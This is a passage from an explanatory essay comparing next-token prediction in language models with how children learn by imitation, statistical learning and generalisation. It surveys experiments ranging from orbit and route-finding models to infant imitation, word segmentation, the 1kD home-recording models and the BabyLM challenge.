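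But the orbit result leaves open whether prediction can lead to Newton's law. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so the network started with no information about which intervals were close together. It never learned this well enough to recover the accurate distances needed to calculate the force.

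Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little random noise to the past positions during training so that it would learn to tolerate small errors. With 100 past positions as input, a probe could recover the size and shape of the ellipse from the model's activations almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. With only the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and approximate speed.

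Both versions learned by prediction, and the one that fitted ellipses predicted better because noise affected it less. A lower loss therefore doesn't always mean that a network has learned the deeper explanation. An ellipse is still more than a surface pattern, since it isn't given in a list of positions. But Liu and colleagues relied on probes to find the force, and a network whose activations contain the force might still fail Vafa and colleagues' harder test, which required using the force on a new task.

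### A route-finding task that next-token training fails

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces an easy task that models fail to learn with ordinary next-token training. It is like finding a route on a small railway with two lines, 7–2–9 and 7–4–1, that meet at station 7. The prompt lists the connections in a jumbled order, and the model has to give the route from 7 to 1. A person can start at 1, work back to 4 and then 7, and reverse the list.

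Ordinary training always supplies the correct earlier tokens. When the network has to predict the 1, it already has the 4 and can look for the connection that starts there. On a longer line, the same shortcut gives every station except the first one after the centre. Only that station requires the network to work out which line leads to the destination. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out that the network therefore has to learn the whole skill from a single token in each example. When the trained network has to produce a route by itself, it isn't given that station and can only guess. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes networks that reached 100% accuracy in training and then failed completely on new examples of the same kind.

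Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The shortcut is good evidence that a network can fit its training data without learning the task. But a transformer can learn the route-finding method if training makes it predict several tokens at once, as *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) and *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) report. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept the ordinary training method and changed only the data, inserting a station from further along the route as a hint. The network then learned to produce such hints itself and solved longer routes. Human writing often contains similar hints, as when a recipe names the dish before it gives the steps.

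What a model learns depends a good deal on whether a shortcut keeps working in the training data. *CausalNTP* (2026) argues that a model's predictions will depend on what determines the answer only if its training data includes variants in which everything else changes. Suppose a maths problem about Anna's apples also appears with Ben's pears, with different numbers in some versions and the same numbers in others. The names and the fruit then no longer help predict the answer, but the numbers still do. Ordinary text provides some of this variety by accident, because many people write about the same things in different words, but nobody has arranged it to rule out every shortcut.

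## Checking how far children learn by imitation

The comparison with children would be weak if children didn't learn by imitation, and Richard Sutton thinks they don't. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that children start by imitating. "No, of course not," Sutton replied. He said that babies wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples to follow, and that animals have basic processes for learning to predict and for learning by trial and error, but no basic process for imitation.

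Patel answered with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. An Arctic seal hunter has to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. Nobody could work all of this out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning "a small thing on top" of trial and error and prediction. In his view, anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Sutton also argues that imitation gives a learner no goal and no standard of truth, but whether children imitate is a separate question.

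His claim is fairly plausible for the first months of life. It is much less plausible for toddlers.

### Newborns

To copy an adult who pokes out her tongue, a baby has to connect what he sees with the feeling of moving a part of his body that he has never seen. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem, and in 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old could solve it. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes one of their experiments. An adult showed babies a blank face and then gestures such as poking out the tongue or opening the mouth. Six students watched videos of the babies, without knowing what each baby had seen, and ranked the gestures by how likely the baby was to be copying them. The rankings favoured the gesture that the baby had seen. Jean Piaget, the most influential developmental psychologist of the time, had thought that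 this kind of imitation developed much later.

Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, ran a much larger test. They showed 106 babies eleven things at one, three, six and nine weeks. Nine were faces, hand movements or sounds, and two were objects that moved in a similar way, such as a spoon poking out of a tube. The babies poked out their tongues more often when the experimenter poked out hers than when they saw the spoon, but they did it about as often when she opened her mouth, smiled or looked sad. They also made happy faces more often when she said "mmm" than when she smiled. There was no gesture, at any age, that the babies made significantly more often when she made it than in all ten other conditions. If the researchers had compared the tongue only with the open mouth, as was common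 in earlier studies, they would have found apparent imitation at one week and at nine.

Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listed 11 flaws in this study that they thought had biased it against finding imitation. They reanalysed its data and found significant copying of the tongue gesture at all four ages. *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) dismisses the reanalysis as post hoc and statistically liberal. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019), in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, reported that 42 babies no more than three days old also copied finger and head movements.

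Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, pooled 336 results from 26 papers. Most of this team had also worked on the 2016 study, but they found a fairly large average effect in favour of imitation. The results varied a great deal. None of 13 differences in method explained why, but the results did vary with the researchers' institution. Davis and colleagues suggest that some laboratories may do something important that nobody has identified, or that researchers may have had enough freedom in analysing their data to find an effect that doesn't exist.

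Whether newborns imitate matters more for theories of social development than for the comparison with language models, since a baby who copies an adult sticking out their tongue hasn't learned a word. Even if newborns don't imitate, Oostenbroek and colleagues think imitation may appear at six to eight months, still before most children say anything recognisable.

### Babbling

Babies can learn to use their voices with nobody to copy. In *Did I just do that?*, Keren-Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues (2021) placed six-month-olds in front of an iPad that showed colourful shapes when the babies made a sound. Within a five-minute session, the babies were making sounds more often. This is the trial-and-error learning that Sutton has in mind.

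A few months later, what other people say starts to affect the sounds babies make. Goldstein and Schwade (2008), in *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*, asked mothers of 9.5-month-olds to speak in response to their baby's babbling or at unrelated times. Babies who got responses quickly changed how they babbled, and the others didn't, although they heard their mothers speak too. The kind of response also mattered, according to *An Association Between Phonetic Complexity of Infant Vocalizations and Parent Vowel Hyperarticulation*. Babies whose mothers answered with a long vowel made more fully voiced sounds, while those whose mothers answered with words made more syllables with a consonant and a vowel.

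The babies took up the pattern of their mothers' speech but not its particular sounds, as if a baby who heard "daddy" had answered "gogo". So they weren't parroting, but they weren't learning by trial and error alone either, since the pattern came from their mothers. *Exploratory dynamics of vocal foraging during infant-caregiver communication* notes that computer models can reproduce this stage of development with some combination of exploration, reward and imitation.

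Sutton is right that nobody gives a baby examples of the muscle movements that produce "da". The baby hears its mother make the sound and has to work out by trial and error how to make something like it. A language model doesn't face this problem, because its training examples and output are both tokens.

### Copying what someone meant to do

By 18 months, children copy adults so readily that psychologists can use imitation to find out what the children think an adult was doing. For *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) made five toys that no child could have seen before. One was a dumbbell that came apart if someone pulled hard enough, and another was a box with a button that sounded a buzzer when pressed with a stick. Ten children watched an adult perform the right action with each toy. Another ten saw only failures, in which the adult's hand slipped off the end of the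 dumbbell or the stick came down beside the button.

The children who had seen only failures performed an average of 4.0 of the five actions, compared with 3.8 for those who had seen the adult succeed. Children who saw no demonstration averaged 1.2, and those who saw the adult handle the toys in some other way averaged 1.0. If the children had copied the adult's movements exactly, their hands would have slipped off the dumbbell too.

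Meltzoff also built a device with pincers that pulled at the dumbbell and slipped off just as the hands had. Of the children who watched a person fail, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the device. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers interpret the movements of people, but not of things, in terms of goals. The conclusion would be safer if another group had seen the device succeed, because toddlers may simply not copy machines. But the first experiment shows that they can copy an action they haven't seen anyone complete.

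Younger infants may be selective as well, though the evidence for this is weaker. In 2002 György Gergely and colleagues showed 14-month-olds an adult who leaned forward and switched on a lamp with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, and others while she held a blanket around herself as if she were cold. A week later, 69% of the first group used their own foreheads, compared with 21% of the second. Gergely and colleagues thought the infants had reasoned about her choice. If she used her head even though her hands were free, there must have been some advantage in it. If she was holding a blanket, she had no better option, but the infants could use their hands.

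Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, found a similar difference, 71% against 29%, but suspected that the blanket had distracted the infants from the head movement. They repeated the experiment, but the adult wore the blanket during five minutes of play beforehand so that the infants could get used to it. This time 73% copied the head touch, although her hands were still occupied. If infants reasoned as Gergely and colleagues thought, the longer play should have made them less likely to copy her, because it gave them more time to notice that she couldn't use her hands.

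In two studies with 63 children altogether, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*) found no significant difference in how often infants copied an adult whose hands were visible and one whose hands were covered. The adult in these studies didn't pretend to be cold, however, so her reason for using her head may have been less obvious. They also discuss an explanation based on posture. Infants who lean down to touch a lamp with their heads usually steady themselves with their hands on the table, so they may find it easier to copy an adult whose hands are also on the table. One-year-olds may therefore be selective because of what they notice and what their bodies can do, without reasoning about the adult's choice.

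### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children sometimes copy more than they need to. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, showed young chimpanzees and three- to four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a tool. Some of the demonstrator's actions had no effect, which was easy to see when the box was transparent. With the transparent box, the chimpanzees skipped the useless actions, but the children still copied them.

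Psychologists call this over-imitation, and children don't grow out of it. For *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor opened it with pointless steps included while real visitors approached. Most of the children who watched copied every pointless step, and so did most of the adults, although nobody had asked them to and they didn't know they were in an experiment. Researchers have found over-imitation in several cultures but not in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans, according to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*. Researchers disagree about when it starts. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* puts it at around 14 months, while Neuroscience News' *Overimitation May Not Signal Social Bonding in Toddlers Just Yet* describes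 a study that found very little of it before age two.

Henrich's seal hunter shows why copying every step, even the useless ones, can be sensible outside the laboratory. A beginner can't tell which steps in preparing the meat make it safe, so he is better off copying all of them. In *‘Over-imitation’*, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues reviewed a decade of research and concluded that the habit is normally useful and that people adjust how much they copy to the task and the situation.

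These findings make it hard to accept that imitation is only a small addition to what people share with squirrels. Sutton may well be right that most animals hardly imitate. But squirrels don't learn language, so explaining how children come to understand it requires looking at what children do differently.

### Repeating speech and going beyond it

Psychologists and linguists have argued about the role of imitation in speech since the 1950s. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), the psychologist B. F. Skinner explained language as behaviour that other people's reactions strengthen. A child who echoes "milk" and gets some milk, or just a smile, becomes more likely to say "milk" again. In a 1959 review of the book, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that "reward" has a clear meaning when a rat presses a bar for food, but that Skinner used the word so loosely that almost anything could count as a reward,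 even the speaker's own satisfaction. Chomsky also emphasised that people constantly say and understand sentences they have never heard before, which they could not do just by repeating phrases they had heard.

Lois Bloom, Lois Hood and Patsy Lightbown later measured how much children imitate by recording six children as they moved from single words to short sentences (*Imitation in Language Development*, 1974). Some often repeated what an adult had just said, others hardly ever did, and each child's habit was fairly stable. The children who imitated tended to repeat words and structures they were still learning, and were less likely to repeat ones they already used freely.

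Since the children who rarely echoed also learned to talk, echoing can't be essential. A child can even learn to understand speech without speaking, and so without imitating anyone out loud. *Understanding Language Without Ability to Speak* (Lenneberg, 1962) describes a boy who had never been able to articulate words but could follow spoken instructions and answer questions about a story. His knowledge of English still came from other people's words, so he did learn by imitation in the machine-learning sense.

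Children also say things they can't have copied. Jean Berko (1958), in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, showed children a drawing of a birdlike creature and told them it was a wug. Then she showed them two and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two...". About three quarters of the preschool children and nearly all the first-graders said "wugs". They had never heard the word, because Berko had made it up. But they had learned only part of the pattern. Far fewer could give the plural of "tass", another invented word, although most could say "glasses".

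Mistakes such as "goed" and "comed" are similar evidence from everyday speech, since adults rarely say them. Gary Marcus and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in Language Acquisition*, collected 11,521 past tenses of irregular verbs from the recorded speech of 83 children. For each child, they calculated

error rate = forms like "goed" / (forms like "goed" + correct forms like "went")

The median rate was only about 2.5%, though one boy's was about 24%. Children typically used the correct form for a while before they first made the mistake. Marcus and colleagues' explanation is that the child first memorises "went", and later learns a rule of adding "-ed" to verbs in general. From then on, "went" normally comes to mind and blocks the rule, but when memory fails, the rule supplies "goed". If they are right, the mistake is a sign of progress, because a child who only repeated what she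 had heard wouldn't make it.

Word order shows the change from copying to generalising more directly. Nameera Akhtar (1999), in *Acquiring Basic Word Order*, taught children made-up verbs, some of them in orders that English doesn't allow, such as "Elmo the car gopping". The two- and three-year-olds sometimes used the strange order themselves, but about half the time they changed it to the normal one. The four-year-olds nearly always corrected it. The younger children therefore knew something about English word order, but their knowledge was still weak enough for a few odd examples to override it. *The Role of Frequency in the Acquisition of English Word Order* (2005) reports that children under three were also more likely to copy a strange order with a rare verb than with a common one. They seemed to know how to use particular verbs better than they knew a rule for all verbs.

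### From copied phrases to grammar

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who worked with Akhtar on related experiments, builds on such findings in *Constructing a Language* (2003). In his usage-based account, children extract grammar from the phrases they hear and use, using general abilities such as noticing similarities and working out what people mean. They start with whole phrases. A toddler may say "Lemme see" as a single unit, without knowing that "me" is a separate word. After hearing "More milk" and "More juice", she forms the pattern "More ___" and can then say "More bath", which nobody has said to her.

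At first these patterns belong to particular words. Tomasello kept a diary of his daughter's early speech and noticed that she used "cut" in only one simple pattern while she used "draw" in several. Later, a child who can say "Mummy push car" and "Daddy throw ball" notices what the two have in common and forms a general pattern in which the doer comes first, then the action, then the thing it affects. She also learns a pattern's limits from what she hears. If adults always say "made it disappear" where she might have expected "disappeared it", she gradually learns to avoid the second.

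In *Early Syntactic Creativity* (2003), Elena Lieven and colleagues looked for signs of this process in 30 hours of recordings of a two-year-old girl. They compared the phrases and sentences from the last hour with everything in the earlier recordings. Close to two thirds were exact repetitions. About three quarters of the new ones differed from something earlier by a single change, such as a different word in the same position.

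Nativists, who follow Chomsky, think that children are born with some knowledge of how grammars work and only have to learn the details of a particular language from experience. They object that repetitive speech doesn't prove that a child's knowledge is limited to particular phrases. Charles Yang (2013), in *Ontogeny and Phylogeny of Language*, considered the finding that young children use many nouns with only "a" or only "the". Most nouns turn up only once or twice in a recording, so they have little chance to appear with both. People also need to say "the bathroom" more often than "a bathroom". Yang calculated how much variety to expect from a child who could combine the words freely, and real children's speech matched the calculation.

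Tests of comprehension also suggest that children generalise earlier than their speech shows. In *Learning Words and Rules*, Yael Gertner, Cynthia Fisher and Julie Eisengart (2006) played sentences with an invented verb, such as "The duck is gorping the bunny", to children aged 21 and 25 months. The children looked longer at a video of the duck acting on the bunny than at one of the bunny acting on the duck. They could use word order to work out who did what without knowing the verb. A defender of the usage-based account can reply that children of that age have already heard many sentences, and that recognising a pattern takes less knowledge than producing it.

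The best-known nativist argument concerns mistakes that children don't make. Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, asked three- to five-year-olds to turn sentences like "The boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy" into questions. A child who had noticed only that "The boy is happy" becomes "Is the boy happy?" might move the first "is" to the front, producing "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" The children made various mistakes, but not that one. Nativists argue that children hear too few such questions to learn the right rule, so they must already expect rules to apply to phrases rather than to the first matching word. Usage-based researchers answer that children have plenty of other evidence that "the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse" works as a unit, since it can go wherever "he" can.

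The two sides agree that children go beyond the phrases they have heard, but disagree about how much must be inborn for them to do so. If nativists are right, a defender of the argument against language models could say that the models also lack an inborn grasp of grammar. But that grasp would better explain why children avoid certain ungrammatical questions than how they know what "bunny" means.

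### How child imitation compares with next-token prediction

Over-imitation is the part of children's copying that looks most like pretraining. The loss depends on every token the author wrote, including spelling mistakes and remarks that add nothing, just as a child may copy a useless tap on a box along with the step that opens it. Both kinds of learner can also move from stored examples to general patterns. A small network that learned to add memorised its training sums long before it could do new ones, and a child says "went" before she applies the general rule and says "goed". The causes may be quite different, but both learners started with other people's examples and ended up producing something that wasn't among them.

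The failed-attempt experiment has no such parallel. A network trained only on hundreds of descriptions of a hand slipping off a dumbbell would achieve a low loss by predicting another slip, whereas Meltzoff's toddlers pulled the dumbbell apart. A model trained on ordinary text might do better, because people often write about what someone was trying to do, and working out the goal helps to predict the next sentence. But even this model would learn about goals only because doing so helps it match what the author wrote, while the toddlers did something different from what they had seen.

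Babbling also differs from pretraining in that what the baby learns depends on what she does. She makes a sound and her mother responds to it. In pretraining, the next token in the training text is the same whatever the model predicts. Reinforcement learning in post-training is closer to babbling, since the model learns from the results of its own answers.

In some ways pretraining is more like a child listening to words than a child repeating them. Sutton accepts that animals learn by prediction, but he doesn't count next-token training as an example because he regards the next token as what the model ought to say, not something that happens to it. That fits a chatbot writing a reply, but during pretraining the model isn't saying anything. The next token comes from someone else's text, much as the next word in a bedtime story comes from the child's father. The child can learn to expect "wolf"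 after "big bad" without saying it.

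## Comparing what children and models learn from patterns alone

Babies learn what to expect in speech long before they can follow a story. Their first problem is finding the words, because people run them together. A baby who hears "happymonkey" has to find out that "happy" and "monkey" are words and "pymon" isn't. One way to do this is statistical learning, which relies only on which sounds tend to follow which. This makes it the part of children's learning that most resembles next-token prediction.

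### Finding words in a stream of syllables

The syllables inside a word follow one another more reliably than the syllables on either side of a word boundary. After "hap" a baby will often hear "py", but a great many syllables can follow "happy". Psychologists measure this with the transitional probability:

transitional probability from A to B = number of times B follows A / number of times A occurs

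In *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport (1996) tested whether babies can pick out words from how often one syllable follows another. They played eight-month-olds two minutes of syllables in a flat synthetic voice, without pauses. The stream consisted of four invented words, "bidaku", "padoti", "golabu" and "tupiro", in random order except that no word came twice in a row. Each word occurred 45 times, so "bi" occurred 45 times and "da" followed it every time, a transitional probability of 1. Any of the other three words could come after "bidaku", so "pa" followed "ku" only about 15 times out of 45, a probability of about 0.33.

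The researchers then played the babies some of the words and some "part-words", such as "kupado", which joins the end of one word to the start of the next. The babies listened to part-words for 7.6 seconds on average and to words for 6.8. Since babies often attend longer to what is new, the researchers concluded that the words sounded familiar.

*Structured Sequence Learning* points out another possible explanation. The babies had heard each word 45 times and each part-word only about 15 times, so they might have noticed only which sequences were more common. In a later experiment, Aslin, Saffran and Newport made two of the four words twice as frequent as the others. A part-word that joined parts of the two frequent words then occurred as often as a rare word, and babies could still tell the part-words from the rare words.

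This kind of learning needs almost no experience. *Statistical language learning in neonates revealed by event-related brain potentials* reports that the brains of newborns, nearly all no more than two days old, picked out word-like units from a stream of syllables. *Statistical learning beyond words in human neonates* notes that many researchers consider the mechanism essential to learning language because it requires no prior knowledge.

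A transitional probability is the same as a next-token probability for a learner that looks only one syllable back. For such a learner, the loss inside a word of Saffran's language would be −log(1), which is zero, and the loss at a boundary would be −log(1/3), about 1.1. So prediction gets harder where words end. Babies may not calculate anything like this. Some psychologists think babies remember chunks of sound and keep the ones they hear repeatedly.

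### From sounds to objects

"Bidaku" doesn't mean anything, so a baby who recognises it has learned only a form. In *Can Infants Map Meaning to Newly Segmented Words?* (2007), Katharine Graf Estes and colleagues tested whether finding a word in speech helps a child learn what it refers to. They played 17-month-olds a similar stream and then showed them two unfamiliar objects, each with its own label. Once the children were used to the pairs, the researchers swapped the labels. Children whose labels had been words in the stream looked longer after the swap, which suggests they had learned which label went with which object. Children whose labels were either part-words or syllables that had never occurred together didn't seem to notice the swap.

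The children in that experiment saw one object at a time, but a real kitchen contains dozens of things that a new word might refer to. Linda Smith and Chen Yu (2008), in *Infants Rapidly Learn Word-Referent Mappings via Cross-Situational Statistics*, showed 12- and 14-month-olds two objects at once while a voice said two invented words, with nothing to indicate which word went with which object. A baby might hear "bosa" and "gasser" with two shapes on the screen, and a little later "bosa" and "manu" with one of those shapes and a new one. Comparing the two scenes shows that "bosa" goes with the shape that appeared both times. Each of the six words occurred with its object ten times over 30 scenes. After less than four minutes, the babies looked longer at the right object when they heard a word.

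This is still statistical learning, because the babies learned which sounds occurred with which shapes, much as they had learned which syllables occurred together. So a child can apparently learn what a word refers to from patterns, as long as some of the patterns connect words with things. A model trained only on text has no scenes to connect its words with, so it has to get whatever it learns about meaning from how words occur with other words.

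### How well these findings hold up

Babies' ability to pick up syllable patterns is less robust than Saffran's experiment suggests. Alexis Black and Christina Bergmann (2017), in *Quantifying Infants' Statistical Word Segmentation*, pooled the available studies and found a small effect in those that closely followed its design, but no significant effect across all studies of babies segmenting words by transitional probability. The results also depended on whether the babies heard a natural or a synthetic voice.

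Elizabeth Johnson and Michael Tyler (2010), in *Testing the Limits of Statistical Learning for Word Segmentation*, found that babies aged five and a half months and eight months could pick out invented words from speech when all the words had two syllables. Both groups failed when some words had two syllables and others had three, though the transitional probabilities were just as informative. Real words vary in length much more than that. But *Infants Generalize Representations of Statistically Segmented Words* reports that 11-month-olds who had learned words from a woman's voice could recognise them in a man's, so what they learn isn't tied to one recording.

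There are similar doubts about learning from ambiguous scenes. Haley Vlach and Scott Johnson (2013), in *Memory Constraints on Infants' Cross-Situational Statistical Learning*, found that 16-month-olds learned a word if its scenes came one after another, but not if scenes for other words came in between. The 20-month-olds learned in both cases. This is hard to reconcile with Smith and Yu's success with younger babies. Adults may not keep a tally at all, and may remember only their guess at a word's meaning. In *Propose but Verify* (2013), John Trueswell and colleagues found that adults who had guessed wrong did no better than chance the next time they heard the word, even though the right object had been in view the first time.

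We can be fairly confident from these studies that babies can learn from patterns in speech when the conditions are simple. How much of a real vocabulary comes from such learning is uncertain, because what babies learn from a few minutes of invented words is a poor guide to what they learn over two years of family life.

### A model trained on the speech around eight children

A Princeton University group led by Uri Hasson recorded nearly everything that 17 babies heard at home. For *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026), the group put cameras and microphones in the babies' 15 American homes. They recorded 12 to 14 hours a day for a median of 944 days, about 1.18 million hours in total. Most other recent collections cover a few hours to a few dozen hours per household.

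Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) used the recordings from eight of the children in *The Richness of Experience*, which appeared as a preprint in March and in *Science* in the autumn. They trained a separate model for each child on the speech in that child's home, between 6 and 27 million words per child.

Each model had two parts. The encoder divided the sound into slices of 20 milliseconds and learned to sort them into 512 kinds. The decoder learned to predict the next kind of slice from those before it. This is next-token prediction, except that the model had to learn its tokens from the audio. Nobody gave it a list of English speech sounds or words, or marked where words begin and end.

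These models received the family's speech day by day, in the order it was spoken, whereas most language models train on shuffled text. The amount rose from two hours a day at two months of age to eight hours a day at 14 months, to match the time that babies spend awake. At the end of each day, the program replayed speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones, so that a model processed 25 to 40 times as much speech as the day had contained. The researchers based this replay on evidence that the brain reactivates recent experiences during sleep.

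English has about 39 phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, such as the "b" in "bat" and the "p" in "pat". The eight models learned an average of 37.5 of them, most within 12 to 15 months of simulated life. A phoneme counted as learned if at least 30% of its occurrences fell into kinds of slices that mostly stood for that phoneme. The only phoneme that several models missed was the sound in the middle of "measure", probably because it was too rare.

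To compare vocabulary, the researchers used monthly reports from the children's caregivers, who ticked off the words a child understood on a standard list of 649. The children understood half the list between 12 and 22 months of age. On average, each model reached a given share of the list within 22 days of its child. The models learned several thousand words in total, including words that weren't on the list.

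The model learned fewer words when the researchers cut its input. They tested this with the model trained on speech heard by a girl they call Coral, who heard about 10 million words a year. With all the speech she heard each day, the model learned nearly every word on the list by 24 months. With 70% of that speech, it learned about nine tenths as many. With 30% it learned only 80 words, and with 10%, slightly less than an hour a day, it learned none. Repetition mattered just as much. When the model went through each day's amount of speech five times or fewer, it learned hardly any words, even from the full recordings. About 25 to 30 times was enough.

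The training schedule may explain part of the collapse. The decoder learned very slowly until the model had completed a certain number of training steps, and less speech means fewer steps per day. A model trained on a tenth of the speech may never have completed enough steps to learn words easily, unless the researchers adjusted the schedule.

The close match with the children's progress is also partly built in. The researchers set the pace of each model's training by the age at which the child understood 50 words, so a model of a slow starter was bound to start slowly. They used the age at which the child knew half the list to set when the decoder sped up, then chose the amount of replay that gave the best fit. The caregivers' reports of understanding stopped at 16 months, so the later parts of the children's curves are extrapolations. The more impressive results are those that nobody tuned,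 such as the discovery of nearly the same phonemes in eight different homes, and the similar order in which models and children tended to learn nouns.

The models' task was also easier than a baby's in one way. The original recordings were full of echoes and background noise, so the researchers transcribed them and had software read the transcripts aloud in eight clear female voices. A baby has to learn from speech even when a dishwasher is running. But the models' input was also missing some things that help a baby, such as the sight of what people are talking about and the melody of a parent's voice.

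The most important qualification is that the two closely matching curves measure different things. A word counted as learned once the model had confidently predicted its sounds at least 15 times, whereas the caregivers reported which words a child understood. Prediction doesn't require understanding, since someone who has heard "Frère Jacques" often enough can predict every syllable without knowing any French. Raviv and colleagues have therefore shown only that a child's experience contains enough patterns to learn the forms of words. Their result doesn't explain how the children got from the form of "juice" to its meaning.

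### Language models on a child's word budget

Researchers studying grammar rather than sounds can use transcripts instead of audio. Since 2023, Alex Warstadt and colleagues have run the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train the best language model on no more words than a child might hear. Entrants get either 10 million or 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech, including speech to children, along with material such as film subtitles and children's books. Many of the tests are pairs of sentences, such as "The keys to the shed are here" and "The keys to the shed is here". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

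In the first year, the winning models, which had an improved network design, scored higher than some models trained on trillions of words. Many other teams tried to imitate childhood by starting with simple sentences and moving on to harder ones, but most gained little or nothing. The winner in 2024, GPT-BERT, learned both by predicting the next word and by filling in missing words. That year the organisers also found that models which used more computing power tended to do better, even on the same text. Going over the text many times is one way to use more, so in 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes. The contest has since added several languages and a track in which models learn by interacting.

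BabyLM has made it much less plausible that a network needs billions of words to learn most of English grammar. It is harder to tell whether the models have learned what children know. In *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) argue that young children can't reliably judge whether a sentence is grammatical, so there are no children's scores to compare with the models' scores on such tests. They tested 45 models, including contest winners, on choosing between "a" and "the", which two-year-olds do all the time.

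The researchers took recordings of 12 children aged two to three talking with their mothers. Wherever a child had said "a" or "the" before a noun, they gave each model the conversation up to that point and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two words. One test, which was about form, used Yang's earlier calculation of how many nouns should appear with both "a" and "the" if a speaker combines articles and nouns freely. Thirty of the models passed, including some trained on only 10 million words. The researchers estimated that the children had heard 10 to 20 million.

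For the other test, which was about function, the researchers measured how often speakers changed the article when they repeated a noun that the other person had just used. When a mother asked, "Is it the dog or the little boy?", her child began his answer with "The dog", since they both knew which dog they were discussing. When another mother asked, "Have you ever had an itch?", her child changed the article because he had a particular itch in mind, and replied, "That's the itch over there." Adults talking to each other changed the article 21.5% of the time.

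| Speaker or model | Words heard or read | Article changed |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged two to three | 10–20 million | 22.6% |
| LTG-BERT, 2024 contest version | 10 million | 43.3% |
| RoBERTa, 2023 contest version | 100 million | 47.5% |
| GPT-BERT, contest baseline | 100 million | 24.7% |
| LTG-BERT, trained on British texts | 100 million | 22.5% |
| RoBERTa, original version | 30 billion | 23.9% |

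None of the models trained on 10 million words passed. They changed the article about twice as often as people did, as if the choice of article didn't depend on what the speakers had in mind. Only two of the 45 models, the LTG-BERT trained on British texts and the original RoBERTa, passed both tests.

Only 0.8 percentage points separate GPT-BERT, which failed at 24.7%, from the original RoBERTa, which passed at 23.9%. The much larger gap is between models near 24% and models above 40%, and the amount of text doesn't fully explain it. The 2023 RoBERTa and the LTG-BERT trained on British texts each read about 100 million words, though not the same ones, and ended up on opposite sides of that gap. The researchers didn't test any models with a billion or more weights, so the results don't cover the models people now use. But they do show that a model can learn the form of "a" and "the" from a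 child-sized amount of text without learning what the words are for.

### Learning verbs from sentence structure

Choosing between "a" and "the" requires keeping track of a conversation. Watching what people do is less help in learning verbs than one might expect. A father who says "Let's see if Granny's home!" may be picking up the phone, and nothing in the scene looks like seeing. Nobody can watch a person "know" or "wonder" either. In 1990, the psychologist Lila Gleitman proposed that children use sentence structure as a clue to a verb's meaning, which psychologists call syntactic bootstrapping. "See" can go before "if Granny's home" and "push" can't, which suggests that "see" has to do with finding something out.

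Jane Gillette and colleagues (1999), in *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning*, showed that adults often can't identify a word from the scene alone. Adults watched silent videos of mothers playing with their children and tried to guess a word that the mother had said in each of six clips. They guessed 45% of the nouns but only 15% of the verbs, and there were a third of the verbs that nobody guessed. Other adults saw no videos, only the mothers' sentences with nonsense words replacing the other content words, and guessed about 52% of the verbs.

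Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, ran an experiment that nobody could run on children. They trained some small language models on about 10 million tokens of speech addressed to children, and others on damaged versions of the same text. One version shuffled the words of each sentence, so that "you can eat your supper when it's cooked" became "can when cooked eat it's your you supper". Another kept the structure and the main verb but swapped the other content words, which gave "you can eat your one when it's built".

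The models then had to pick the right verb for ordinary sentences, such as "tell" in "Can you tell me more?". Both kinds of damage reduced accuracy, but shuffling reduced it more, especially for verbs of thinking and perceiving. In one type of model, accuracy fell by nine percentage points for verbs like "want" and "know" and by five for verbs like "push" and "eat". When the researchers repeated the experiment with nouns, losing the neighbouring words reduced accuracy more than losing the word order.

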